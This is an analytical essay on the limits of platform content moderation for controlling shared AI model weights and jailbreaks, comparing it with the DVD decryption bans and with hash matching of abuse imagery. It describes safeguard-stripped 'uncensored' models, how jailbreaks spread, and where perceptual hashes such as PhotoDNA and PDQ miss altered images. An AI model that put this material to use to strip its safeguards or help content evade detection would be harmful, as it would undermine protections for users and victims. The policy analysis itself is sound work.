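# Limits of platform content moderation as a model for controlling the sharing of AI models and jailbreaks

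## Content moderation, model weights and jailbreaks

Content moderation is a platform's rules on what its users may share and the work of enforcing them. Enforcement includes finding posts, pictures, videos or files that break a rule, removing them or making them harder to find, and hearing appeals from people who think a decision was wrong. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's main law on online platforms, defines moderation similarly. In the text that the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, it means what a provider does, by machine or by hand, to detect, identify and address material that is illegal or conflicts with the provider's own terms.

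Large platforms have moderated posts and videos for about two decades. More recently, services that host AI models have faced the same demand to moderate, as have forums where people share jailbreaks, which are ways of getting an AI system to do what its developer tried to prevent. A harmful model resembles other harmful uploads in some respects, but people run models, and platforms developed their methods for content that people look at.

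### From rule to appeal

Platforms usually moderate content under their own rules. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), 99% of platforms' moderation decisions in the EU in the first half of 2025 enforced their terms and conditions, and almost none removed material that someone had reported as illegal.

Next the platform has to find what breaks the rule, either through user reports or with software. Notice and takedown is the legal version of user reporting, in which someone reports an item as unlawful or infringing and the host (any service that stores and serves what its users upload) removes it. The two main kinds of software are classifiers, which estimate whether a new item belongs to a banned type, and hash matching, which compares a short fingerprint of an uploaded file with those of known banned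 files. The balance between reports and software varies greatly. Of the hate speech Facebook removed, its systems found over 97% before any user complained, up from 23.6% when it began publishing the figure (Facebook, 2021). Hugging Face, the largest host of AI models, relies heavily on user reports, according to *Monet* (2026), a study of image models tailored for harmful services.

Then a person or a program decides. Reviewers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, first judge whether the item breaks any rule, then label it with the rule it breaks. They also prioritize more serious cases. In *Hard Questions*, Schultz (2018), then Facebook's vice president of analytics, gives the example of a nude photograph. The company would remove it in any case, but reviewers would move it up the queue if a man had posted it to take revenge on a former partner.

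A platform can respond in ways other than removing the item. It can ban the user or call the police, or it can take a milder step, such as dropping the item from its home page and search results. Between these extremes, it can add a warning screen, block the item in certain countries or show it only to people who have logged in.

The last step is an appeal, first to the platform and then, in the EU, to an outside body if that fails. Eleven certified bodies now hear these disputes. Users currently pay nothing, and the platform bears the cost whether it wins or loses (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026, *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*). Reporting and appeal tools can be hard to reach. On 30 November 2026 the Commission made binding a promise by Meta to put its tool for reporting illegal content within two clicks, down from 11 to 20 (The Brussels Times, 2026,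 *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*).

The whole sequence assumes that the host controls where people see the item. For a Facebook post, this is close to true. Someone may have saved a copy, but most people who would ever have seen the post would have seen it in Facebook's feed, and removing the post stops it from appearing there.

### A file of weights

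Training a model produces one or more files of numbers, called the model weights. Anyone who has the weights and a suitable computer can run the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and let people send requests to the model. Others let anyone download the weights, and people can then run the model without asking anyone. A model released this way is called an open-weight model.

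Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can make a changed version, called a derivative, by training the model further on new examples, merging it with another model, compressing it to run on a smaller machine, or attaching a small add-on file called an adapter. Most derivatives are harmless and many are useful, but some are made to undo the developer's safeguards, which are the training and filters meant to make a model refuse harmful requests. A safeguard-stripped model is a derivative whose trained refusals someone has deliberately removed. Uploaders tend to call these models "uncensored" or "abliterated".

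People share all of these through model hubs, which are sites that host AI models. Hugging Face is the biggest general hub, and Civitai specialises in image models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and traced which were derived from which. One IBM language model had 146 recorded derivatives over five generations. Eighteen were made directly from IBM's file, five by further training and the rest by compression, and only two of the eighteen had derivatives of their own. Deleting IBM's original would leave the 146 derivatives in place, because each is a separate upload with a different fingerprint.

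The information attached to a model also shrinks as people modify and re-share the model. About a third of the models in the dataset had no model card, the page where an uploader describes the model and its purpose. Across generations, the cards got shorter and licences became more permissive, sometimes in violation of the parent model's terms. A condition that the first developer set may well be missing two generations later, and a moderator who relies on the description may find there isn't one.

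When a hub deletes a weights file, it removes only its own copy. Copies on other people's disks keep working because they need no permission or update from the hub or the developer. This is why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the spread of risk after a release as irreversible, describes safeguards as relatively easy to remove, and concludes that prevention alone is not enough once weights are public.

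Nobody can recall a downloaded photograph or a downloaded model. Unlike the photograph, which always shows the same scene, the model can produce new material for as long as someone runs it.

### Content and tool at once

*Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) gives the fullest account of why models are difficult for the platforms that host them. It argues that models are among the trickiest things platforms have had to govern because a model both contains content and is an open-ended tool.

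The first half of the argument depends on memorisation. Researchers have shown that GPT-J, an open language model, can reproduce at least 1% of its training data. If a simple request extracts an illegal text or image from a model, then hosting the model looks much like hosting a compressed file containing it, and it would be odd for the law to treat the two differently. Cases are harder when the output was never in the training data in that form, as when a model assembles a biography of a private person from scattered facts or speaks new words in someone's voice. The hub usually cannot see the training data, and even if it could, it might not foresee what the model would piece together.

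A model is a tool that can serve purposes its maker never thought of. A moderator can see what a picture contains by opening it, but a weights file shows only numbers. To learn what the model can do, the moderator has to run it, and the result depends on what the moderator thinks to ask.

Gorwa and Veale set out three criteria a hub could use instead. It could judge a model by its *intended* use, as shown in the title and description; by its *realised* use, acting when it learns of actual abuse; or by its *potential* use, based on what the model is capable of. They liken these to the legal standards of intent, knowledge and strict liability. Judging intended use takes little effort, but it relies on what the uploader writes. Judging realised use requires evidence about events that happen outside the hub. Judging potential use requires proper testing, and a hub that applied this criterion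 strictly would have to remove many general-purpose models that people use for ordinary work.

In an early case from 2022, the machine learning researcher Yannic Kilcher trained GPT-J further on more than 130 million posts from a notoriously hateful message board, had it post there over 30,000 times, and uploaded it to Hugging Face as GPT-4chan. The company had no content policy that covered such a model. Its chief executive first proposed leaving the model up if Kilcher added disclaimers and switched off the features that let casual visitors try it. Staff later blocked access altogether, explaining that they could find no licence or gate that would restrict others to research use. One user objected that "a model is a tool", and the objection has some force, because a researcher building a detector for toxic speech and a person planning a harassment campaign would have downloaded the same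 file. A login page can limit who sees a picture, but with a model it limits only who takes the first copy.

Gorwa and Veale make a modest proposal for "evidence packs", standard templates for what a complainant should supply to show that a model could cause a certain kind of harm or that someone has misused it elsewhere. These would help with a legal gap. Under EU law, a host risks liability once a notice lets a diligent operator recognise illegality without a detailed examination, and a claim that needs scientific testing to verify probably falls short of that. Someone would still have to do the testing, and someone at the hub would have to be able to tell a good pack from a bad one.

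### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. It is often just a short text. People can retype, translate or reword it, or post a picture of it, so it is easier to share than a weights file of many gigabytes. Hash matching is a poor defence because rewording the text changes its hash.

On the other hand, a jailbreak is useful only while the system it targets remains vulnerable. If the model runs on the provider's own servers, the provider can retrain it or add a filter, and the jailbreak may then stop working however widely its text has been posted. The fix may be partial, and a variation may still work. Even so, the provider is usually a different company from the one hosting the text, and it can at least learn from a public post what to fix. With open-weight models, however, a downloaded copy does not change when the developer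 releases a better version, so a jailbreak that works on that copy will keep working.

The word "moderation" can mislead because it covers two activities. AI providers moderate what a chatbot produces, mostly before the user sees it and often without the user noticing, while social platforms moderate what people post, mostly after it is posted. A jailbreak defeats the moderation of chatbot output, and a ban on sharing jailbreaks is an attempt to compensate by moderating what people post.

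### Who compares AI with social media, and why

*Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* (Appel, 2024) compares chatbots and social networks on some two dozen features, with the aim of helping regulators avoid mistakes that others have already made. Both have opaque algorithms and need moderation, among other similarities, but a social network connects people with each other, whereas a chatbot's users talk to the chatbot itself. Appel judges the differences to be mostly ones of degree and recommends transparency, access for researchers and independent oversight.

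Others use the comparison to recommend practices to AI companies. In *AI’s Content Moderation Moment is Here*, Gahntz (2023), a policy researcher at Mozilla, called on AI companies to publish moderation reports like those social media companies already publish. He distinguished moderation inside the model, through rules of use, and by the host. Vykhrest (2025), who had worked on safety at TikTok, argued in *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash* that AI developers could skip years of trial and error by borrowing what trust-and-safety teams already knew, such as building safety in from the start and involving the people at risk.

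These lessons are sensible, but they mostly concern how a company should run a service it controls. None of the features in Appel's comparison deals with what happens to a copy after its removal. A reader could accept nearly all her recommendations and still doubt that deleting a weights file achieves much.

EU law has also begun to treat AI services like platforms, but unevenly. In August 2026, the Commission added ChatGPT to the DSA's list of very large search engines, which puts it under the Act's strictest rules (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Those rules start at 45 million monthly users in the EU. Model hubs reach the public through a much smaller number of developers. Gorwa and Veale noted that even GitHub, the dominant site for sharing software, reported only 11 to 12 million such users in 2023.

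### Legitimacy, cost and effectiveness

A ban on DVD decryption code can be compared with a ban on a language model on three points: whether the people subject to the rule accepted it and whoever made it, what resources enforcement required, and whether removal reduced access or harm.

A rule is legitimate when the people subject to it accept that its maker had the right to make it and applied it fairly. Nobody can measure that acceptance directly, but appeals give some indication of it. By the European Commission's count, users in the EU have appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms since the DSA took effect, and the platforms reversed 30% of them. The 30% is not an error rate for all moderation, because people tend to appeal when they think they have a case. The outside bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025. That figure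 needs even more caution, because Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report May 2026* shows that in many rulings for users, the user won by default because the platform never sent the disputed content.

Political and legal challenges indicate whether people accept the rule-maker at all. Agence Europe's *In Europe, DSA has been used past 2 years* reports that the Commission has used its appeal figures to answer American charges that the DSA is a tool of censorship. The figures did not settle the dispute, and in September 2026 the US government announced that it would join the attempt by X, Elon Musk's social network, to overturn a €120 million fine under the EU's transparency rules, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. Even if a platform decides individual cases well, people may still reject its authority, or that of the state behind it, to decide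 them.

The burdens of moderation include money, staff and over-removal, which harms users by removing items that broke no rule. All of these burdens are high for models because each one may need an expert's time. Civitai reportedly had fewer than ten employees when Gorwa and Veale studied it. Hugging Face may soon have a rich owner. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), announced an agreement to buy it for $12.93 billion. He also said the hub has more than 3 million models, and Gorwa and Veale saw little evidence that anyone could easily automate a serious assessment of even one.

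Published figures are most misleading about effectiveness. Platforms often report how many items they removed, which measures activity rather than results. Meta's *Content actioned*, its own note on the statistic, gives the example of spammers who share 10 million posts with the same bad link. When Meta finds the link and removes the posts, it reports an enormous spike, though it has not become better at fighting spam and the figure does not show how many people saw the posts. The share of content found before a user reports it has a similar flaw because it leaves out whatever nobody found. Removals and exposure can even move in opposite directions. After Meta cut back its enforcement, removals of hateful posts on Facebook fell to their lowest level since 2018, while Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* describes small rises in how often users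 saw violent content and harassment.

Facebook's preferred measure is prevalence, the share of all views that go to content that breaks the rules. The reasoning is that content does harm by being seen, which Schultz put as a formula:

total impact = views of violating content × impact per view

If harm is measured by how many people see a post, a hateful post that a million people see in ten minutes is far worse than one that ten people see in half an hour, however quickly the platform removed each. This measure is persuasive for posts but works badly for model weights, because a model's page views are a very poor indicator of the harm it causes. A single download can supply an automated system that generates thousands of abusive images, and the people who see those images never visit the hub that hosts the model.

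For models and jailbreaks, effectiveness therefore has to cover access, displacement, persistence and harm. Access is whether someone who wants the item can still get it, and with how much effort and skill. Displacement is the move of users or material to another service after a ban. Persistence is whether the item remains available elsewhere after its first host removes it. Harm is the hardest to measure. Schultz conceded that Facebook could not quantify the relative harm of different kinds of post, and the harm done with a model happens where its host cannot see it. Harm also does not necessarily fall when access does. If a ban deters the curious but determined users find another copy, downloads may drop sharply while harm barely changes.

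## The ban on sharing DVD decryption code

The closest legal precedent for a ban on sharing jailbreaks is Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which the US Congress passed in 1998. It forbids people to break the digital locks on copyrighted works or to give others the means of doing so. A year later, a small program that unlocked DVDs, called DeCSS, appeared on the web. The film studios sued to have it removed and won, but the program remained easy to find.

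The ban largely failed to stop people from sharing the code, but the same law worked fairly well against companies that wanted to sell DVD-copying products to ordinary households.

### Breaking a lock and supplying the tool

In *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit traced section 1201 to Congress's fear that pirates could copy and spread digital works faster than copyright owners could find and stop them. Congress therefore chose to act before anyone had copied the work.

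The law covers two acts. Circumvention means getting past a lock without the copyright owner's permission. Trafficking means making, importing, offering or providing a tool for that purpose, even for free. The statute, as published by the U.S. Copyright Office, makes a tool illegal if someone designed it mainly to get past a lock, if it has little other commercially significant use, or if the supplier markets it for getting past locks.

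The law also distinguishes access controls, which keep people from playing a work at all without permission, from copy controls, which let them play it but not copy it. Congress banned trafficking in tools for circumventing either kind, but it banned the act of circumvention only for access controls. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in *RealNetworks, Inc. v. DVD Copy Control Association, Inc.* (2009), explained that Congress left this gap on purpose, because copying can be fair use (limited copying that US law allows without permission, for example in criticism or teaching). Someone may therefore be free to get past a copy control on their own disc even though it is illegal to sell them the software to do it.

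Section 1201 has permanent exemptions, including ones for libraries, law enforcement, encryption research and security testing. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can add temporary exemptions, on the Copyright Office's advice, for people the ban prevents from using works in lawful ways. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* covers, for example, the use of film excerpts in documentaries and university teaching. The next set of temporary exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, the Office received 43 renewal petitions and expects to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which drew enough opposition to need a full review. In the previous round the Office refused an exemption for research into the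 trustworthiness of AI systems, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

A temporary exemption covers only circumvention and is no defence to trafficking. A film lecturer may decrypt a DVD for a class, but the exemption doesn't allow anyone to supply the lecturer with the program. Some permanent exemptions are broader, and one lets an encryption researcher give a tool to a collaborator. Publishing is riskier, because a court deciding whether someone qualifies for that exemption has to consider whether the way they spread their findings advanced knowledge or helped infringers.

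Researchers had reason to worry about where that line fell. The Congressional Research Service's *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* describes how Edward Felten, a professor who had defeated a protection system for digital music, was threatened with liability if he presented his findings. Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer, faced criminal charges for trafficking. Neither episode led to a definitive ruling on the law's meaning.

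### DeCSS in court

The studios delayed releasing films on DVD until they had copy protection they trusted. The Content Scramble System (CSS), which dates from 1996, encrypts the film on the disc, and licensed players contain the secret keys needed to play it. Licensed manufacturers had to keep the keys confidential and prevent their players from sending the film to a recording device.

In September 1999 Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two people he had met online reverse-engineered a licensed software DVD player, found its keys and wrote DeCSS. The evidence suggested that Johansen wanted to play DVDs on Linux, a free operating system with no licensed player. But DeCSS ran on Windows and produced an unlocked film file that was as easy to copy as any other.

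Eric Corley, who published the hacker magazine *2600*, posted the program that November with an article about it. He said that leaving out the code would have been like printing a story about a picture without the picture. Hundreds of other sites posted DeCSS at about the same time. The studios sent letters demanding its removal, and some sites refused. In January 2000 the studios sued, and within the month a judge ordered Corley to take the program down. He did, but he kept links to other sites that had it and urged more sites to post copies. He and his co-defendants called the linking "electronic civil disobedience".

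Corley mainly argued that the First Amendment, the US Constitution's guarantee of free speech, protects code because code is speech. The Court of Appeals accepted that code can be speech, reasoning that a recipe is speech even though the cook needs an oven, and that programmers communicate in code much as musicians communicate in notes. But the court also found that a program makes a machine do something. Somebody has to read, understand and act on a recipe before it produces anything, whereas DeCSS needed little more than a click.

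The court therefore treated the ban as a restriction on what the program does, with a side effect on what it communicates. Such a restriction is valid if it serves a substantial government interest unrelated to suppressing expression and doesn't burden substantially more speech than necessary. The judges compared the DVD code ban to a ban on skeleton keys that open jail cells, which would be valid even if some of the keys had slogans on them.

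Whether the ban covered links was a harder question. Lewis Kaplan, the trial judge, worried that website owners would stop linking to useful pages for fear that DeCSS was somewhere on them. He therefore required clear and convincing evidence that the person responsible for a link knew the program was there, knew that offering it was unlawful, and kept the link in order to spread it. The appeal judges upheld his order without deciding whether the Constitution required such a strict test. A similar test might suit a forum moderator dealing with posts that point to a jailbreak. It would not protect everyone who links as part of a news story, since Corley considered himself a journalist and still failed Kaplan's test.

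Kaplan acknowledged that DeCSS was widely available and did not expect his order to make it disappear, but he hoped the decision would put other people on notice. His evidence of harm was indirect. Advertisements for pirated DVDs had risen sharply after the program's release, and websites about compressing films recommended it, but nobody had shown how many illegal copies came from DeCSS. The appeal judges saw two unattractive alternatives, impairing some communication or tolerating some decryption, and left the choice to Congress.

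Meanwhile, copying the code had become a form of protest. Within months of its release, DeCSS was available both as a ready-to-run program and in several versions that programmers could read. Opponents of the ban printed the code on T-shirts and turned the method into a long poem. These versions were partly a joke, but they also made the legal point that if a person may explain in English how decryption works but may not publish a program that does it, someone has to decide where the explanation ends and the program begins.

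### The HD DVD key on Digg

In 1999 most of the people posting DeCSS ran their own websites. By 2007 a large platform might have to enforce the same law against its own users. Digg was a news site whose users submitted stories and voted them onto the front page. That spring, people began posting a key for HD DVD, a high-definition successor to the DVD. The key was a number short enough to fit in a headline.

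The owner of the protection system sent Digg a cease-and-desist letter, according to Fox News, and Digg began deleting posts. TechRadar reported that it also deleted some users' accounts. Users answered each deletion by posting the number again, and Boing Boing's *Digg users revolt over AACS key* (2007) describes a front page on which every item contained it. At nine that evening, on 1 May, Digg's co-founder Kevin Rose gave up. He wrote that the site had complied to avoid being shut down, but that after hundreds of stories and thousands of comments he understood that users would rather see it "go down fighting" (quoted in Redmond Channel Partner's *Diggcom Users Rebel Over DVD CopyProtection Locks*, 2007).

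The users were angry at Digg as well as at the law. Digg had always told them that they were the moderators, and now its staff were overruling them on behalf of an outside company. Some also suspected a conflict of interest, because Digg had run an advertising campaign for HD DVD the year before. Boing Boing suggested a compromise in which Digg would replace each post it received a notice about with the notice itself. This would have obeyed the letter of the law and kept the key online, since each notice would have contained the key.

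Digg's staff spent most of a day removing the key, and far more people ended up seeing it than before. Few of them could have used it, because a key is useless without software that can apply it. Most users who posted it were probably protesting censorship and had no plans to copy a film. The revolt is therefore evidence of how badly removal can go wrong for a platform, but much weaker evidence about piracy.

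### youtube-dl

The software-sharing site GitHub faced a similar demand in October 2020, when the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) asked it to remove youtube-dl, a program that downloads videos from YouTube. The RIAA complained that the program helped people get past YouTube's protection and that its documentation invited them to pirate several popular songs, according to Engadget's *GitHub revamps copyright takedown policy after restoring YouTube-dl*. In an ordinary copyright notice, the sender complains that someone has copied a work.

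GitHub took youtube-dl down, and users uploaded it again. Some attached the code to the RIAA's takedown notice, which GitHub had published. ZDNet's *GitHub reinstates youtube-dl library after EFF intervention* reports that GitHub warned users they might lose their accounts if they kept uploading the code.

Unlike in the Digg case, the host, GitHub, then examined the complaint more closely. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, disputed the RIAA's legal claim in a letter, and GitHub concluded that the claim had no merit and restored the program in November. Many people had used it for purposes unrelated to music. WITNESS's *Archivists' Victory over Overbroad Copyright Claim* describes human rights organisations that relied on it to preserve online video. While the program was still down, GitHub told one of these organisations that section 1201 was outdated and too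 broad when applied to source code, but that GitHub had to comply. GitHub also promised to change how it reviewed such complaints and set aside $1 million to defend developers against unwarranted ones. By the following year, this fund had become a fellowship at a Stanford law clinic, which GitHub's *Standing up for developers* (2021) presented as independent legal support for programmers without a large company behind them.

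Six years later, the legal question behind the complaint is still open. Yout, a website that saves copies of YouTube videos, sued the RIAA in 2020 for a declaration that its service was lawful. It lost in a district court in 2022 and appealed. As Van der Sar (2025) explains in *Yout and RIAA Clash in Court Over YouTube's Alleged Copyright Barriers*, Yout argues that anyone with a browser can already see the videos, so there is no technical barrier to bypass. The RIAA replies that permission to watch a stream doesn't include permission to download it. GitHub sided with Yout, warning in *Yout amicus* (2023) that a broad reading of the law would discourage developers from experimenting. The appeal was still undecided when TorrentFreak's *Yout.com Hopes Supreme Court's Cox Ruling Helps Its Case* (2026) reported on it this spring.

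AI companies now have a stake in the answer. Record companies suing Suno, which makes a music generator, asked to add a claim based on the same YouTube protection. Suno argues that the protection limits copying, not access, and that the law doesn't forbid getting past a copy control. In August a judge let them add the claim, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Saylor Grants 1st Motion to Amend Complaint in UMG v Suno* (2026). Law360's *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says* reports a similar early ruling against a company that makes video models. Both rulings only let the claims go forward. Much can still depend on whether a lock controls access or copying, a distinction most users would struggle to make.

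### Whether the ban failed

As a way of making DeCSS unavailable, the ban plainly failed. Companies that wanted to sell DVD copying software had a much harder time.

RealNetworks, which sold media software, had won a section 1201 case in 2000. In 2008 it began selling a program called RealDVD for $29.99. According to Courthouse News Service, the program let people save DVDs, including rented or borrowed ones, to as many as five computers. RealNetworks had paid about $30,000 for a CSS licence, and its program kept the saved films encrypted. Judge Marilyn Patel stopped distribution within days and extended the ban with a preliminary injunction in August 2009, so RealDVD was for sale only briefly, as Kramer notes in *RealNetworks Loses First Round In DVD Software Lawsuit*. An earlier ruling had gone against 321 Studios, another seller of DVD copying software.

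Patel wrote in her ruling that it may well be fair use for someone to keep a backup of a DVD they own, but supplying the tool to make one was still illegal. She pointed out that such a tool cannot distinguish a personal backup from any other copy. She called it an "excellent question" whether the public would be better off with the product on sale, but declined to answer it because Congress already had. At the time, there was no legal way to copy many DVDs, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Studios win injunction against controversial DVD copying software* (2009).

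The ban worked much better against a licensed supplier that sold at a published price and could easily be served with court papers than against volunteers who gave code away. A household that might have paid $30 for a fairly restrictive product could go without or look for a free program with no restrictions. Some would have gone without, and the studios counted that as a success, since a product sold in shops reaches people who would never search for decryption code.

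It is unclear how much money this saved the studios. Patel did not need proof of lost sales, because the law let her presume that the harm would be irreparable. According to the ruling, the studios took in about $12.5 billion from selling DVDs and another $2 billion from rental outlets in 2007, eight years after DeCSS appeared. A freely available bypass had evidently not destroyed the business. The ban was not the only reason, because films were large files, home connections were slow, and many people presumably just liked buying discs.

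A similar law covering jailbreaks would probably be most effective at stopping companies from selling access to a jailbroken model as a polished service, and least effective at stopping people from sharing the text of the jailbreak.

### What the studios did instead

Some studios also added deliberate errors to their discs as extra protection. The errors disrupt copying software, but ordinary players skip them. This gave developers of copying software more work but did not stop them. Patel found that RealNetworks' engineers had spent more than a year on software to avoid the errors.

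HD DVD had a better defence than DVD because its licensing body could revoke a compromised key so that it would not open new discs. The body revoked a key in the spring of 2007, but hackers published a replacement within weeks, and the old key still opened every disc that had gone on sale before the change. Developers of open-weight models are in much the same position, because they can change future releases but not the copies people have already downloaded.

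The larger change was in how films reach people. In 2007 the studios earned only about $800 million from internet downloads, video on demand and pay-per-view combined, roughly a twentieth of their home-viewing revenue in the figures Patel cites. Streaming has since taken over much of that business, mostly because customers found it convenient, but it also gave the studios more control. A streaming service can update its player and keys whenever it likes, and close the account of a customer who abuses it. People still make illegal copies of streamed films, but they can no longer rely on one program that opens every disc ever sold. An AI company that keeps its weights on its own servers has the same advantage over someone who shares a jailbreak.

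### Why a bypass is hard to suppress

Small size is part of the reason. The HD DVD key fitted in a headline, and people could print DeCSS on a shirt. A jailbreak is at least as easy to share. A court could reasonably decide either way on whether to treat it like code. It is usually written in ordinary language, which may make it legally more like Corley's recipe than his program. But a user can paste it into a chatbot without understanding it, and the Court of Appeals thought a recipe differed from code because a recipe needs a human to understand it.

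A bypass also tends to have lawful uses, and the people who want it for those uses are often the most willing to defend it in public. Linux users, film lecturers and human rights archivists all had good reasons to want a tool that pirates could also use. Safety researchers are in a similar position with jailbreaks. An exemption for them helps only if it also lets someone give them the jailbreaks, and the temporary exemptions under section 1201 do not let anyone supply bypass tools.

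Trying to remove something can also draw attention to it. People made new copies of DeCSS, the HD DVD key and youtube-dl because somebody had tried to remove them, and many of those people had shown no earlier interest in decrypting or downloading anything. These cases are famous because removal backfired, whereas a host that quietly removes an obscure tool after a complaint doesn't make the news. Removal may therefore work more often than the well-known cases suggest, particularly when few people care about the item and the host hasn't promised its users that they are in charge.

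## Automatic matching of child abuse images and the Christchurch video

Content moderation works best against pictures of child sexual abuse. Hardly anyone defends sharing them, whereas many of the people who reposted DeCSS thought the ban on it was wrong. Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA in 2009 to recognise such pictures, and large platforms have since used it and similar programs. They all rely on hash matching, so once someone has identified a picture, software can find copies of it without a person having to look.

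The same method did worse in March 2019, when a gunman broadcast his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. Facebook had the original video but still let hundreds of thousands of copies through.

### Exact hashes

*Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, divides hashes into cryptographic and perceptual. A cryptographic hash matches only exact copies of a file. The software runs all the file's bytes through a fixed series of mathematical operations to produce a short string of bits. Identical files always produce the same string, but the string doesn't indicate what the picture shows.

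Changing a single bit of a file is enough to defeat an exact hash, as McKeown and Buchanan (2022) point out in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*. People often do this by accident. Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019), who tested matching software on Australian police files in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, noted that the services people use to share pictures often change the format or add a watermark. An exact hash would then treat the picture as a new file, even though a viewer would still see the same picture.

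### Perceptual hashes

Software computes a perceptual hash from the picture as a viewer sees it. Microsoft has never published PhotoDNA's full method, but Steinebach (2024), in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, pieced together the likely steps:

1. The software converts the picture to shades of grey and shrinks it to 26 by 26 pixels, which discards colour and fine detail.
2. It divides the small picture into 36 overlapping blocks.
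3. In each block it measures how strongly the brightness rises and falls, both across and down. This gives four numbers between 0 and 255.
4. The 144 numbers from all the blocks make up the hash.

Compressing or resizing a picture barely changes the shrunken version, so the hash barely changes either. To compare two pictures, the software calculates the distance between their hashes and reports a match if it is below a chosen threshold.

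The arithmetic is easier to follow in PDQ, a program that Facebook released for anyone to use in 2019. A PDQ hash has 256 bits, and the distance between two hashes is the number of bits that differ. Facebook's engineers suggested this rule:

A and B match if d(A, B) ≤ 30

Here d(A, B) is the number of differing bits. For two unrelated pictures, each bit is like a coin toss, so about 128 of the 256 should differ. A distance of 30 is very unlikely to arise by chance.

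Dalins and colleagues tested PDQ on 225,887 abuse images from ten police investigations. After they converted the images to other file formats, 99.96% still matched, as did most images with added text. PDQ did much worse when an edit removed or covered much of the picture. Its developers had said it suited pictures nobody had altered to escape detection.

Some perceptual hashes distinguish unrelated images much better than others. McKeown and Buchanan tested several on a million photographs and found that one gave the same hash to 5,527 of them, whereas PDQ gave unrelated pictures very different hashes.

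### Misses and false matches

A looser threshold catches more altered copies but also more innocent pictures. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel measured this by running PhotoDNA on about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. With the threshold at 150, PhotoDNA missed 24.1% of the pairs that a person would call the same picture and wrongly matched one pair of different pictures. At 175, it missed 17.8% and wrongly matched 32 pairs.

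Steinebach's results were much better. In the same range of thresholds, PhotoDNA recognised about 99% of copies after ordinary compression and resizing, and he found no false matches in a set of 2,000 pictures. The lack of false matches is weak evidence, because that set contains only about two million pairs, while 200,000 pictures contain about 20 billion. An error that is rare per pair would probably not show up in the smaller set. Steinebach warned that a service checking billions of images might need a stricter threshold.

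Claims about accuracy also have to be read with the number of comparisons in mind. A European Commission report put PhotoDNA's false positives at no more than 1 in 50 billion. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced that figure to a 2019 report by Farid, which did not explain how he got it. Their own result at the stricter threshold was one wrong pair in about 20 billion, but a platform compares each upload with a whole list. At that rate, an innocent photograph of a face would have about one chance in 6,500 of matching something on a list of three million pictures, and at the looser threshold about one in 200. Both estimates are rough and probably too high, because celebrity portraits look more alike than most of what people upload. But even an error rate of one in a million uploads would produce a thousand wrong matches per billion.

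This is why *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) recommends that people review possible matches. According to Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, Meta reported a false positive rate of 0.12% after appeals in 2024. That figure presumably leaves out users who were wrongly flagged but never appealed.

### Who keeps the lists

A perceptual hash is useful only if somebody has already examined the picture and added its hash to a list. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) is the main keeper of these lists in the United States. By law, US companies must report suspected child sexual abuse material to NCMEC when they become aware of it. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, it received 21.3 million reports that year, and those from companies contained 61.8 million files. NCMEC analysts review a file at least three times before adding its hash to the list. By the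 end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies that had chosen to use them.

The number of reports is a poor measure of how much abuse material is circulating. Reports fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, but NCMEC warned that the drop reflected changes in reporting, including a new way to bundle reports of viral items, according to the campaign group Fight the New Drug.

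Only 48% of the images and 28% of the videos that companies reported in 2025 were unique. The rest were further copies, which hash matching can find without people having to look at them. Dalins and colleagues estimated that Australian police were seeing the same material again hundreds of thousands of times a year because software had failed to recognise it.

Each match stops only one copy on one service, so known images keep spreading. Pictures of one child have circulated for 20 years and turned up more than 1.4 million times in files sent to NCMEC.

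The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British non-profit, keeps a similar list. In 2025 it confirmed that 311,610 reports contained or led to abuse material, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. IWF's *All-time hash data* shows 3,224,085 hashes on the list at the end of that year, with 54 members subscribing.

Technology companies founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017, and it runs a list of hashes of terrorist and violent extremist content. At the end of 2024 the list held about 2.3 million hashes, representing some 408,000 distinct images, videos and documents (GIFCT, 2025). Only members can use the list, and a match does not lead to automatic removal, because each company applies its own rules. GIFCT had 33 members at the end of 2024, and its *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) reports seven more, including GitHub and the AI company Anthropic.

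### AI images that are on no list

*CaseLinker* (2026), which describes a system for analysing child exploitation cases, calls hash-based tools highly effective for known material but notes that they cannot detect new material. This was always a weakness, but generative AI makes it worse because an offender can now produce new pictures in large numbers.

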